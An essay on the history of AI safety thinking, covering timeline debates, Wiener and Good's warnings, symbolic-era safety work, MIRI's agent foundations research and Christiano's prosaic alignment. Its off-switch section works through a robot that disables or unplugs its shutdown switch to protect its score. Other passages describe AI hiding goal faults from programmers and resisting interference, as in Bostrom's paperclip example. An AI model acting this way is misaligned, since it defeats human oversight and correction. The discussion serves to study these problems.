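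Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about computing power. Kokotajlo expects AI systems to keep getting far more out of a roughly fixed supply of computers for a long time, while Erdil does not think there is enough evidence for this. Their disagreement partly reverses the positions of 1976, because Kokotajlo, who forecasts the earlier date, relies on something like McCarthy's belief that better programs can do the work of better machines. Unlike McCarthy's, however, his argument does not depend on new Einsteins to make theoretical breakthroughs. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030, argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that deep learning has advanced without much new theory and needs a great many well-defined experiments, a kind of work that AI does well.

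### How a late date makes safety work look less urgent

Suppose a safety project takes three years and a funder can start it now or in 2030. A funder who expects AGI in 2040 has good reasons to wait. Researchers will know more by 2030 about the systems they have to make safe, and until then the money can go to problems that are already hurting people. A funder who expects AGI in 2027 can't wait, and may decide that even a project started today would finish too late.

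Forecasters in late 2026 differ in this way over whether to pause AI development. Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, gives the shortest estimate (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

| Forecaster | Expectation without a slowdown | View on a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | One chance in three of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year | Pause work on better frontier algorithms until safety and security catch up |
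| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researchers in 2027, more likely than not | Pausing or substantially slowing down is "incredibly urgent" |
| Erdil | About 20% for AI beyond every human expert before 2029; full automation by 2040 as a median | Too early |

The dates are probably only one of the causes of these differences. Erdil and Kokotajlo also disagree about how well future AI systems will treat people, and someone who already fears AI may find evidence for an early date more convincing.

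A forecast with a late median can also include a considerable chance of an early arrival. Erdil's median is 14 years away, but his figures imply about a one-in-five chance that a funder who waits until 2030 will be too late. According to Patel, both debaters agreed that their probabilities did not differ hugely and that the world needs a workable plan either way. McCarthy's range of five to 500 years likewise allowed for human-level AI by 1982, though most people would hear it as "not soon".

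Predicting that human-level AI will arrive soon does not by itself lead people to work on safety. In his 1978 essay, Moravec thought machines might equal humans within a decade. He concluded that the evolution of culture and technology, which is much faster than natural selection, might then completely replace it.

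## Which dangers did researchers see between 1960 and 2005?

Moravec expected machines to equal people and did not treat this as a danger. The MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener had been alarmed by much weaker machines in 1960. Wiener, who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, based his warning on programs that learned to play games. If the favoured method shapes what people count as a danger, then researchers who wrote explicit rules would have worried about faulty rules, and those who expected machines to learn would have worried about losing control. This was partly true between 1960 and 2005, but there were exceptions in both groups.

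### Wiener, Samuel and the checkers program

Arthur Samuel of IBM had written a checkers program. It scored positions by a weighted sum of features, much as Shannon had proposed for chess, but it adjusted the weights itself based on earlier games. Wiener (1960) reported in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that after 10 to 20 hours of play, such programs could clearly beat the person who had programmed them.

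Wiener used this to attack the common belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it. He argued that once a machine learns its own policy, its designer no longer understands many of the steps behind its decisions. It also acts faster than people can follow, so they may not realise they should switch it off until the damage is done. They must therefore be sure that the purpose they give it is the one they "really desire". He imagined a learning machine in charge of a nuclear arsenal. It could not practise on real wars, so it would have to learn from a war game. If the game's scoring rules differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win under those rules and destroy the country.

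Only part of this argument depends on learning. Wiener also described a bottle factory that does not learn but is programmed for maximum productivity, and it bankrupts its owner by filling the warehouse with bottles nobody will buy. A badly chosen purpose is dangerous in any fast machine that carries out its instructions, and learning makes the mistake harder to notice in time.

Wiener's views had also changed more than once. In a 1949 draft for *The New York Times*, quoted by Vice, he wrote that every degree of independence in a machine that learns is "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes". A year later he was more concerned about people. *The history of digital ethics* (2025) quotes his fear that some would use machines, "though helpless by themselves", to control the rest. In 1952 he thought computers were too simple to threaten anyone with a will of their own, according to Samuel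 (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*. The checkers program may have helped to revive his 1949 fear. Samuel wrote that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation".

Samuel had first answered Wiener in *Science* in September 1960. A machine "is not a genie" and "does not possess a will", he wrote, in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules that the programmer specified. He was right that his program had no aims beyond those he had given it. But the owner of the bottle factory is still ruined, because the machine does exactly what he asked. Samuel's account of subsidiary intentions allows for this problem, since a programmer who sets a goal may not foresee everything that follows from it.

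Samuel's confidence that people would stay in charge of machines rested on his view of AI methods. In *Artificial Intelligence: A Frontier of Automation* (1962), he called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man" and distinguished research that aims to understand intellectual processes from research on random networks that imitate the brain. In Burck's *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?* (1964), Samuel argued that a machine could do nothing until somebody had shown it how to proceed, so people would always have to understand more than their machines did. He acknowledged one apparent exception. In theory, the techniques behind Rosenblatt's perceptron might produce a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of people. Samuel thought this was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

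The article supported him with an estimate that copying the brain would cost more than $1 quintillion, at 5 cents for each of 10 billion cells and 1 cent for each connection. That sum is correct only if every cell connects to every other. With Burck's average of 100 connections per cell, the cost would be about $10.5 billion. Nobody in 1964 could train a network with several layers, which gave Samuel a better reason for doubt than the cost. Still, his is the clearest case of a judgement about methods deciding what counted as a danger, because he saw that his reassurance might not apply to brain-like machines and set them aside as too unlikely to matter.

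### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the war, expected the kind of machine that Samuel dismissed. In December 1958 he lectured on perceptrons at the research centre of IBM, where Samuel worked. He said that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that "an 'explosion' will clearly occur" (Good, 1959, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*). He thought this explosion might lead to Utopia or to human extermination, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

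The famous version is in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It has five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. Those machines could do the same, so there would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.
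5. The first such machine is therefore the last invention that people need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good's argument is weakest between its third and fourth steps. A machine that designs better than any human can presumably improve on human designs, but this doesn't establish how much each new machine will improve on the last. If every generation is 10% better than the one before, fifty rounds of improvement produce a machine 117 times as capable as the first. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 points to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the total gain never reaches 20 points. Good gave no reason to expect one pattern over the other. He did respond to B. V. Bowden, who had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as clever as a man because having children was easier. Good replied that a machine built at twice the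 cost would probably be ultraintelligent.

He was also much keener on building such a machine than his reputation as an early prophet of doom suggests. His paper begins by declaring that human survival depends on building one early. He suggested valuing it at a "megakeynes", a million times the economist John Maynard Keynes's estimated worth to the world, though he added that "the sign is uncertain".

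Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would most likely contain a vast artificial neural network. It would learn from reward and punishment, much as a child does, and use an ordinary computer for the more formal parts of its thinking. He acknowledged that he might be wrong, because the brain's parts are unreliable and a machine with reliable ones might not need so many working at once. None of the five steps in his argument mentions neural networks. The argument works equally well for a symbolic program that can design symbolic programs, so researchers could worry about an intelligence explosion without believing in neural networks.

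The choice of method affected how suddenly Good expected the intelligence explosion to come. In the 1958 lecture he guessed that an artificial brain would be of little use until it was nearly large enough to start the explosion, which would leave people very little time to adapt. He therefore considered it especially important to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers, since this would lengthen the transition. This was an early safety argument for the rival method, although Good expected neural networks to matter. He also had reservations about Rosenblatt, noting that Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems and listing the choice of a good name among Rosenblatt's main contributions.

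### Checking rules and explaining advice

Safety work in symbolic AI was more modest. By the 1970s, researchers were building expert systems to advise on matters such as infections and cancer treatment, and they worried that the advice might be wrong or that doctors might have no way to judge it.

MYCIN, a Stanford program that recommended antibiotics, could explain its questions and recommendations. If it asked for a test result, the doctor could type "WHY" to see the rule it was trying to apply. After a recommendation, typing "HOW" displayed the rules that had led to it. This worked because the program's reasoning consisted of rules that people had written. William Clancey, who worked on the project, pointed out in 1983 that displaying the rules often fell short of a real explanation. One rule told the program not to give tetracycline to children under eight. The drug stains growing teeth,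 but the program did not contain that reason. A doctor treating a dangerous infection might sensibly accept stained teeth, and the displayed rule would not help the doctor decide.

Verification means checking a program for errors before anyone relies on it. In 1982, Motoi Suwa, Carlisle Scott and Edward Shortliffe wrote a checker for a cancer-treatment program. It listed combinations of conditions and looked for cases where rules conflicted or none applied. Suppose one rule recommends penicillin for a severe infection and another forbids it for patients with an allergy. Of the four combinations of severity and allergy, a severe infection in an allergic patient triggers both rules, and a mild infection in a patient without the allergy triggers neither. Because a program compares the rules only with one another and not with patients, it can find both faults without any medical knowledge but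 can't tell whether penicillin is the right drug.

These are the dangers one would expect people to see in a system made of rules. Prestige is only one possible reason researchers focused on them. It may also have mattered that expert systems already existed and interested companies and hospitals, while there was no ultraintelligent machine to test.

### A planner told to do no harm

Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni made a research problem of mistakes that engineers could treat as ordinary bugs, such as a planner throwing away a plate while clearing a table. Their 1994 paper, *The First Law of Robotics (a Call to Arms)*, started from Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being. They asked how to define harm, how an agent can avoid it without impossible amounts of computation, and what it should do when avoiding harm conflicts with its goal.

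They responded by adding two kinds of constraint to a planning program. A "dont-disturb" constraint requires that if a condition holds at the start, no step may make it false. It overrides the goal, so the planner has to give up if it can't find a harmless plan. A "restore" constraint is weaker. For example, a robot may open the fridge and should shut it again by the end, but if it can't both achieve its goal and shut the fridge, the goal takes priority.

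Suppose the table-clearing robot has two dont-disturb constraints. Unbroken plates must stay unbroken, and leftovers must stay on a plate or in the fridge.

| Step the planner considers | Harmful effect in its description | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|
| Throw a plate in the bin | The plate breaks | Rejects the step |
| Lower a plate into the sink | The plate breaks if the sink has no mat | Lays a mat first |
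| Wash a plate with food on it | The food is no longer on a plate | Puts the food in the fridge first |

Weld and Etzioni called laying the mat "confrontation", because the planner removes the condition under which the step does harm. They called moving the food "evasion", because it satisfies the constraint in another way. Checking for violations takes fairly little computation, though finding a plan may still take a very long time. A planner already has to detect when one step would undo the work of another, such as closing the dishwasher before loading it, and the same mechanism can detect when a step would violate a constraint.

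If the fridge is full, the robot might make room for the leftovers by taking out somebody's insulin and leaving it on the counter. This breaks no plates and loses no food, and nobody wrote a constraint about insulin, so the planner classifies the plan as harmless. Adding that constraint would fix this case, but other omissions would remain undiscovered. The planner can also have wrong information. If the fridge has lost power, the food spoils even though the plan satisfies every constraint. Planners of this type were designed as if their information were complete, their actions had predictable effects, and nothing else changed the world. A child opening the fridge would violate the last assumption. Asimov's robots also had to prevent harm, not just avoid causing it, and Weld and Etzioni only sketched how to extend their system to do that.

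The technique needs a written list of each action's effects, which a trained neural network does not provide, so researchers could not simply apply it to later systems. But the difficulty of listing everything that matters remained, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* described it in 2016 as the problem of negative side effects. Symbolic researchers had therefore found one of the central problems of alignment 22 years earlier. Weld and Etzioni expected commercial and social consequences, warning that "society will reject autonomous agents" that nobody could make safe. Their concern was much milder than Good's, which was the extermination of the human race.

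### Did believers in learning and computing power worry sooner?

The earliest scientific warnings came from people who expected machines to learn. *TASRA* (2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, names Turing, Wiener and Good as computer scientists who warned of the danger after novelists had. Turing proposed educating a machine like a child in 1950, and in 1951 he said we should expect the machines to take control at some stage. But symbolic AI hardly existed before the mid-1950s, so its practitioners could not have given warnings as early as Turing did.

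The pattern is less clear in a longer list that runs to about 2005. The list groups people by the method they emphasised and by whether they warned that advanced machines might escape control or harm humanity.

| Emphasis | Warned of danger | Mostly confident or welcoming |
|---|---|---|
| Learning or raw computing power | Turing, Wiener, Good, Vinge, Bostrom | Samuel, Moravec, Kurzweil |
| Explicit knowledge or deliberate design | Minsky, Yudkowsky | Newell, Simon |

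Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, based his predictions on the growth of hardware and wrote in 1993 of the possible "physical extinction of the human race". *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) describes how Ray Kurzweil started from the same growth and was much more hopeful. Moravec called intelligent machines the final step in "a revolution in the nature of life" and looked forward to it. Samuel fits the hypothesis least well, because he was a pioneer of machine learning and spent two decades denying that there was much to fear.

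The symbolic side had exceptions too. In a 1984 afterword to Vinge's story *True Names*, Minsky warned that a machine free to choose its methods might misinterpret our goals before we noticed. Like Wiener, he cited the tales of the sorcerer's apprentice and the monkey's paw. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded an institute for safe AI in 2000, had little faith in neural networks.

Five of the eight people in the upper row gave warnings, compared with two of the four in the lower row. If method made no difference, a split at least this favourable to the hypothesis would still occur more than half the time. Even that calculation overstates the evidence because it treats the twelve people as independent, although Good had worked with Turing and Vinge borrowed from Good. The twelve are also on the list because they wrote about the distant future, which most people who trained neural networks in the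 1980s did not do. Minsky would move to another box if he were classified by his remarks from 1964, when he was predicting machines smarter than people and *Fortune* counted him among the optimists.

### Why did the founders say so little?

The founders of AI said less about danger than Wiener or Good did, but their field was aware of it. The 1972 survey that Michie published also included a question about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by machines. About half of the respondents called the risk negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial. Few of them seem to have thought the risk called for research.

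Simon and Minsky expected AI to succeed early but said little about controlling it. In 1964 Simon still stood by his prediction that a computer would be world chess champion by 1967, and Minsky expected machines to be smarter than people in many ways within thirty years. Distant timelines are therefore a poor explanation for the lack of attention to control in the 1960s, though they better explain it in the more cautious years after 1973.

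There is less evidence for fear of losing money. Moravec blamed this fear for silence about slow computers, not about danger. Samuel worked for IBM, which sold computers to nervous customers and so had an interest in his reassurances. But he was still giving them in 1981, years after he had left for Stanford, and he probably meant them.

Distaste for science fiction is easier to document. Good complained that people seldom discussed the intelligence explosion "outside of science fiction", and he expected some readers to find his remarks fanciful. Samuel answered Wiener by talking about genies and magic. In 2003 the astronomer Martin Rees, who took other threats to humanity very seriously, placed Vinge and Kurzweil at or beyond "the visionary fringe" and compared belief in a coming singularity to belief in the Rapture. A young researcher could reasonably conclude that working on the subject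 would not help their career. This effect came from the prestige of the topic rather than of a method, so it would have discouraged symbolic researchers as much as anyone else.

According to Burck, commentators in 1964 worried most about mass unemployment, which had also worried Wiener. Another fear was that people would hand over moral and social decisions to computers, which could happen even if machines never became intelligent. Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT made this the central concern of his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*.

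The warnings of the early 2000s depended even less on any particular AI method than Good's had. Bostrom deliberately defined superintelligence without saying how anyone would build it. In 2003 he described a machine that makes paperclips until it has turned the Earth into factories, which is Wiener's bottle factory example with a far more capable machine. Wiener's owner could have shut the factory down if he had found out in time, but Bostrom added that the paperclip machine would have a reason to stop people from interfering, since interference would mean fewer paperclips.

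## Why did the first alignment researchers set neural networks aside?

Bostrom's paperclip machine would try to stop people from interfering with it. One of the first organisations to try to work out how to build a machine that would not was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky helped to found in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its researchers treated the problem mainly as one of mathematics and did very little work on neural networks before 2016, a few years before powerful AI systems based on them arrived.

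### Theory before machines

Open Philanthropy, which later reviewed MIRI's research in unusual detail, believed that very few other people were paying much attention to the alignment problem when MIRI began writing about it in 2001. At the time, Yudkowsky hoped to design a safe AI himself. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) described a mind as a large system of specialised, interdependent processes on five levels, from code up to deliberation. The designer of such a mind would decide what each process was for, whereas nobody decides what the parts of a trained network are for.

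For several years the institute mostly wrote for the public and held conferences. In 2013 it took its present name and turned to technical research. Its agent foundations agenda, which Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein drafted in 2014, concerned how an idealised agent should reason and make decisions.

MIRI's researchers argued that people may at some point lose the ability to correct an advanced AI, so they can't count on learning from their mistakes. Without a good account of how a machine should reason, people will make many mistakes, and even a small one could be disastrous. Soares, by then MIRI's director, explained in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016) that the researchers chose problems by imagining they had a computer the size of Jupiter and looking for obstacles to designing a safe AI that would still remain.

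### How likely is a digit that nobody has calculated?

Ordinary probability theory deals with missing information, but it does not help a reasoner who has all the information and lacks the time to work out what follows from it. An outside reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) illustrated this with the digit of π in position 10^100. The definition of π settles that digit, so the probability of a 7 is either 0 or 1 under the usual theory. A sensible person who can't do the calculation would say 1/10, and a theory of logical uncertainty should explain why that is a good answer.

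Such a theory has to respect logic. The digit has exactly one value, so the probabilities of the ten possible values should add up to 1. The theory also has to respect patterns. If each value has turned up about a tenth of the time so far, a reasoner with no faster way to calculate the digits should expect the same of later ones. In 2016 MIRI's researchers published one method for each requirement. Soares called the simplest versions "brute force" methods and reported that they did not fit together.

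Later that year Scott Garrabrant and colleagues combined the two in a theory called logical induction, which treats probabilities as prices. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true. Suppose a program keeps pricing "this digit is 7" at 20 cents. A trader who sells one share for each digit collects 20 cents every time and pays out $1 about one time in ten, and so earns about $100 over a thousand digits. Or suppose the prices of the ten possible values of one digit add up to $1.20. The trader sells one share of each, collects $1.20 and pays out exactly $1. Logical induction requires prices that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can exploit for unlimited profit at limited risk. If a program meets this one condition, its prices must eventually fit both logic and patterns.

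These methods are nowhere near practical. A reviewer noted that the method for respecting logic takes double-exponential time. If that means 2^(2^n) steps, then n = 10 requires about 10^308 steps. Soares counted this as progress, replying that earlier theories of ideal reasoning could not be computed at all.

The problem does not depend on how anyone builds the machine. A neural network that writes software also has to predict what a long program will do before running it. Soares expected that practical advanced AI would "almost certainly not be logic-based", and said MIRI used logic because mathematicians already had good tools for claims such as "this program outputs 7". MIRI's solutions are less general than the problem, though. A theory about sentences in formal logic may not help much with a network that never represents its predictions in that form.

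### A robot that accepts its off switch

Suppose the table-clearing robot gets 10 points for finishing and chooses whatever gives it the highest expected score. Its owner has noticed something odd and has a 30% chance of switching it off. The robot could disable the switch first, losing 1 point for the delay. It could also smash a plate, losing half a point and making the owner certain to press the switch. Its choice depends on how many points it gets for being switched off.

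| Points for being switched off | Leaves the switch alone | Disables the switch | Smashes a plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | **9** | −0.5 |
| 12 | 10.6 | 9 | **11.5** |
| 10 | **10** | 9 | 9.5 |

The robot disables the switch if it gets no points for being switched off, and provokes its owner into using the switch if it gets too many. The last row shows utility indifference, which gives the robot exactly as many points for being switched off as it would have expected for carrying on, so it has no reason to interfere either way.

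But the robot also has no reason to keep the switch working. If the switch's cable lies across the kitchen floor, and unplugging it saves time worth 0.2 points, the robot's expected score is 10.2 points if it unplugs the cable and 10 if it doesn't. The designer could add a penalty for unplugging the cable, but would then need to list every other way of making the switch useless, much as Weld and Etzioni had to list everything their planner must not harm.

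In comments that Soares published, Yudkowsky wrote that the first version of utility indifference, by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, had "completely failed to work". He still counted it as progress, because people had previously only joked about how dangerous it might be to hold the off switch.

The table does not specify whether the robot plans by searching through written rules or by running a trained network. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, applied the same reasoning to learning systems. If a system knows that programmers would repair a badly specified goal once they noticed it, the system has an incentive to hide the fault. The argument assumes that the system consistently picks the action with the highest expected score. A trained network may do so only roughly, or only in some situations, and MIRI's theory could not show how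 closely a given network fits the assumption.

### Did MIRI bet against neural networks?

If these problems arise for any method, MIRI's researchers could have studied them in neural networks. One explanation for why they did not is that they shared the low opinion of networks common in AI at the time. The most cited evidence is Yudkowsky's post "Logical or Connectionist AI?" of 17 November 2008. According to the summary by MinibearRex (2012), who reran the post on the forum LessWrong, Yudkowsky describes logical and neural-network AI as just two designs out of many.

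Yudkowsky criticized symbolic AI too, writing that the usual kind would not become generally intelligent even on a computer the size of the moon. He accepted that backpropagation worked well on many practical problems, but the marketing of neural networks annoyed him. He complained that people outside the field still thought of neural networks as the rebellious new idea, though the networks had been failing to produce real AI for thirty years. He therefore saw himself as resisting a fashion, though he added that the networks' failure proved nothing by itself.

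His forecast was still wrong. Before the rise of deep learning, according to a member of MIRI's staff, Yudkowsky did not expect neural networks to matter much. He thought that methods that were neither symbolic AI nor neural networks would reach milestones such as winning at Go. A critic has also claimed that Yudkowsky still preferred symbolic AI in about 2015, but this claim rests on the critic's memory of a Facebook discussion, and the critic has since called that memory unreliable.

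Gwern and a MIRI staff member offer another explanation. In Gwern's account, Yudkowsky always accepted that neural networks could work. His main objection was that nobody could see what they were doing, so they would be far harder to make safe than a system designed to be mathematically tractable. He misjudged the timing, but so did almost everyone in 2008, when the best networks could do little more than read handwritten digits. The MIRI staff member describes the institute's research as a bet on finding a kind of AI that would be easier to align. They thought the bet would probably fail but was worth making.

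The 2008 post supports this account less than one would expect. In it, Yudkowsky didn't present opacity as a danger, and even said that a neural network was in one respect easier to analyse than a program full of hand-typed logic, because more of the thinking happened inside the computer, where he could look at it. In another post that year, he did mock designers who boasted of not knowing how their network worked. By 2016, Soares was making the safety argument explicitly. He doubted that people could make an advanced AI's reasoning reliable without a principled understanding of it.

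Soares also thought that basic research could influence which kind of powerful AI came first, and suspected that this was one of his main disagreements with Open Philanthropy's advisers. MIRI's bet depended on this belief because, even if MIRI was right that neural networks were opaque, a safer method would help only if it was ready before companies built powerful neural networks, or if people were willing to wait for it.

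Yudkowsky has since admitted misjudging what neural networks could do. In a conversation published as Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021), he said GPT-3 was some evidence that AI was advancing faster than he had expected. He credited Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, with something like an advance prediction of it. But he still did not believe that simply making GPT-3 about 1,700 times larger would make it equal to a human. In 2023 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that GPT-4 had gone further than he thought stacking more layers of transformers, the network design that GPT models use, could go, and he said yes when Fridman asked whether his intuition had been wrong.

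This admission is about ability, so it does not refute the objection about opacity. As late as 2023, Gwern quoted Neel Nanda, a leading interpretability researcher, as saying that nobody knew what deep networks do.

### What happened when outsiders reviewed the work

Agent foundations was a highly principled method, but by 2016 this earned it little respect from AI researchers. Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether their low opinion was right. It asked MIRI for its best recent results and received four papers and one unpublished result. Four of the five concerned logical uncertainty. Open Philanthropy sent each paper to two of its four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. It also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. Daniel Dewey, a staff member, spent about 100 hours trying to understand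 the agenda, and everyone involved in the decision then met for a day.

Before the reviews came in, Soares estimated how likely an outside reviewer was to call each paper good.

| Paper | Soares's estimate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 10% | Impressive work that few could do |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 25% | Very mixed |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | Neither outside reviewer much impressed |
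| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 8% | One found gaps in the proofs; the other thought it added very little |

He was right to expect a cool reception overall, but he gave one of his lowest estimates to the paper that did best. The paper considered a program that rewrites itself and needs proof that each new version is safe. Kurt Gödel proved that a formal system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so the program cannot simply trust its own proofs. Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar built a hierarchy in which each level can justify trusting the one below. The reviewer thought only about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately, but pointed out that nobody had yet applied the work to an actual self-updating program.

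Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. Its advisers agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

Some of the criticism was a matter of taste. One outside reviewer, who admitted reading several of MIRI's papers carelessly, wrote that the researchers had "no real computer science sensibilities". An adviser said that *Inductive Coherence* did not feel, "to my aesthetic", like a deep result. The adviser also made a more substantial objection, that the paper guarantees what a reasoner will do eventually, while safety depends on what a system does after thinking for a limited time. The adviser preferred research like double Q-learning, which corrects a common learning method's tendency to overestimate how well actions will turn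 out.

All four advisers also co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the rival agenda published that year. They were probably as well qualified as anyone to judge MIRI's work, but they had already chosen a different approach. Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most favourable to MIRI.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for a year. It had considered about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. MIRI (2016) still announced the grant as its largest so far. The funder was unsure of its own verdict, valued having some researchers who thought differently, and wanted to reward MIRI for drawing attention to alignment early. It also worried about MIRI's reputation. It believed MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made some AI researchers more dismissive of alignment, or reluctant to work on it for fear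 of being associated with MIRI. If so, one organisation's low standing had harmed alignment research as a whole, including research that used other methods.

A year later Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. The main new evidence was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher whom the field regarded as outstanding. The funder wrote that it had not previously found anyone of comparable standing who was so enthusiastic. Its advisers' views on balance still left it sceptical, but it had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement.

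Reputation clearly mattered to this decision, since it was one of the funder's conditions for giving the review so much weight. That was partly reasonable, because few people could judge the mathematics and a funder that can't check a proof has to rely on someone who can. The work had also changed. During the first review, logical induction was still unpublished and only Dewey and Christiano had assessed it. The grants continued, and Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for many of Open Philanthropy's recommendations, lists a further $2,652,500 over two years.

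### The 2016 turn to machine learning

MIRI announced a second agenda in May 2016, two months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Taylor and colleagues set out eight problems for systems built with something like current machine learning:

- noticing when the training examples do not settle how to treat a new case;
- imitating people reliably on difficult tasks;
- helping an overseer to judge the system's work;
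- pursuing goals about the world rather than about the system's own sensor readings;
- learning concepts that leave out strange borderline cases;
- achieving a goal with few side effects;
- stopping when a result is good enough;
- removing incentives to deceive people or compete for resources.

The first problem had already caused trouble in Tom Dietterich's laboratory. Dietterich, a computer scientist, told alignment researchers about a program that had learned to identify insects on microscope slides very accurately. It was actually recognising the size of the bubbles in the slides, which differed because the laboratory had prepared the slides for different insects on different days. A safe system would detect that bubbles and insects both explained its examples, and would request clarification about which one mattered.

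This agenda overlapped a good deal with *Concrete Problems*, but it gave more space to questions nobody had explored and less to existing research. It also required stronger guarantees, such as a system that makes no significant mistakes after a certain point. Open Philanthropy could not review it properly because MIRI had hardly started on it. The funder also doubted MIRI's ability to carry it out, since only one recently hired researcher, Jessica Taylor, had much hands-on experience with machine learning.

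Agent foundations remained an important part of MIRI's work. In 2019 Garrabrant and Abram Demski described it more fully in "Embedded Agency", which discusses agents that are part of the world they reason about. MIRI also began keeping much of its research private because it feared helping others build dangerous AI sooner. Around 2022 it moved its main effort from technical research to warning the public and policymakers, and by late 2025 it supported only a small amount of technical alignment work.

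One MIRI employee, speaking personally, has called agent foundations a "slam dunk at the time" because its ideas became basic to later discussions of agency. The employee also thinks an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 was the right bet, though it produced essentially nothing. Both judgements are hard for an outsider to check, because a bet with a small chance of success will usually fail even when it was wise, and MIRI has published little about what the later project attempted.

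### What received less attention

MIRI studied several problems of trained networks late or hardly at all. It made recognising unfamiliar cases and overseeing a learning system formal parts of its programme only in 2016, though machine learning researchers had been working on parts of the first problem since at least 1992. MIRI also did little work on training systems to reason from human examples and approval. Christiano was developing this alternative to agent foundations, and Dewey thought it more promising.

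Interpretability is the most surprising omission. If the main objection to neural networks was that nobody could see inside them, one response was to try to develop ways to do so. None of the eight problems in the 2016 agenda was mainly about interpretability, although it would have helped with the third. Someone who thought interpretability was hopeless could reasonably have looked for another kind of AI, but MIRI's researchers had little direct experience to base that judgement on.

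MIRI isn't solely to blame for these gaps. It spent only $1.65 million in 2015, and there were no impressive neural networks to examine before about 2012. Its choices mattered because so few other people were working on the long-term dangers of AI.

### Prejudice or a losing bet?

Yudkowsky's low expectations of neural networks were reasonable in 2008, given how little they could do then. Those expectations became harder to defend as deep learning improved, and MIRI did not produce an agenda for it until 2016.

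His complaint about marketing concerned how networks looked, or at least how their supporters presented them. The objection about opacity instead concerns whether anyone can check a system before relying on it, so improving a network's performance does not answer it. David Parnas, who had no connection with MIRI, made much the same objection to trained networks.

MIRI was more patient with its own methods than with neural networks. Its researchers counted an algorithm as progress even though it was too slow ever to run, but gave little attention to networks that already worked on small problems. They could defend this by saying that the algorithm was meant to clarify an idea, while the networks were meant to be useful.

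Dewey considered whether AI researchers had been unfair to MIRI in turn. He thought social barriers explained part of their lack of interest, but probably not most of it. The reviewers had described the papers accurately, which people who dismiss work out of hand seldom do. AI researchers had also taken up other problems that MIRI promoted, including how to make a system accept correction, so they were not simply avoiding everything associated with MIRI. In 2017 he put the chance that agent foundations would prove very helpful at about 10%.

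Yudkowsky slowly changed his mind about what neural networks could do, but he remained just as pessimistic about safety. In a review of the book he and Soares published in 2025, Clara Collier objected that they had reached the same conclusions about deep learning as about the very different systems he imagined in 2008. A MIRI employee answered that the argument had never depended on the method. That is fair for the off switch, because the robot's incentives are the same however it is built. But Collier also pointed out that today's most capable systems learn from human writing, which carries human values and ways of thinking. A general theory of agents cannot settle whether that makes them safer, because the question is about one particular method.

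## What changed when alignment research turned to ordinary deep learning?

While MIRI looked for a general theory of agents, Paul Christiano argued in a November 2016 blog post that alignment researchers should mainly study existing learning methods. He called this work prosaic alignment, meaning research that assumes companies will build AGI with roughly the methods already in use. According to Filan (2021), who interviewed him for a podcast, Christiano completed a doctorate in learning theory in 2017, joined OpenAI and eventually ran its language model alignment team.

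### Christiano's argument

He reasoned in five steps:

1. Companies might build AGI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. Christiano put the chance above 10%, because learning algorithms with plenty of data and computation had done surprisingly well against programs whose designers had to understand "how to think".
2. They would probably train such a system by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things out and does more of whatever earns a reward. Nobody knew how to express human wishes as a reward. A program rewarded for a company's profits might make cheaper widgets, but it might also manipulate governments.
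3. Building the system would not reveal how to align it. Having it might make alignment research several times faster, but it would contain no new ideas and so would not supply a missing insight.
4. Researchers could therefore start at once, with nearly as good a chance of success as they would have later.
5. The work would matter most if AGI came soon, which was also when existing methods were most likely to produce it. He guessed that an hour of alignment work was worth about ten times as much if AGI arrived within 15 years.

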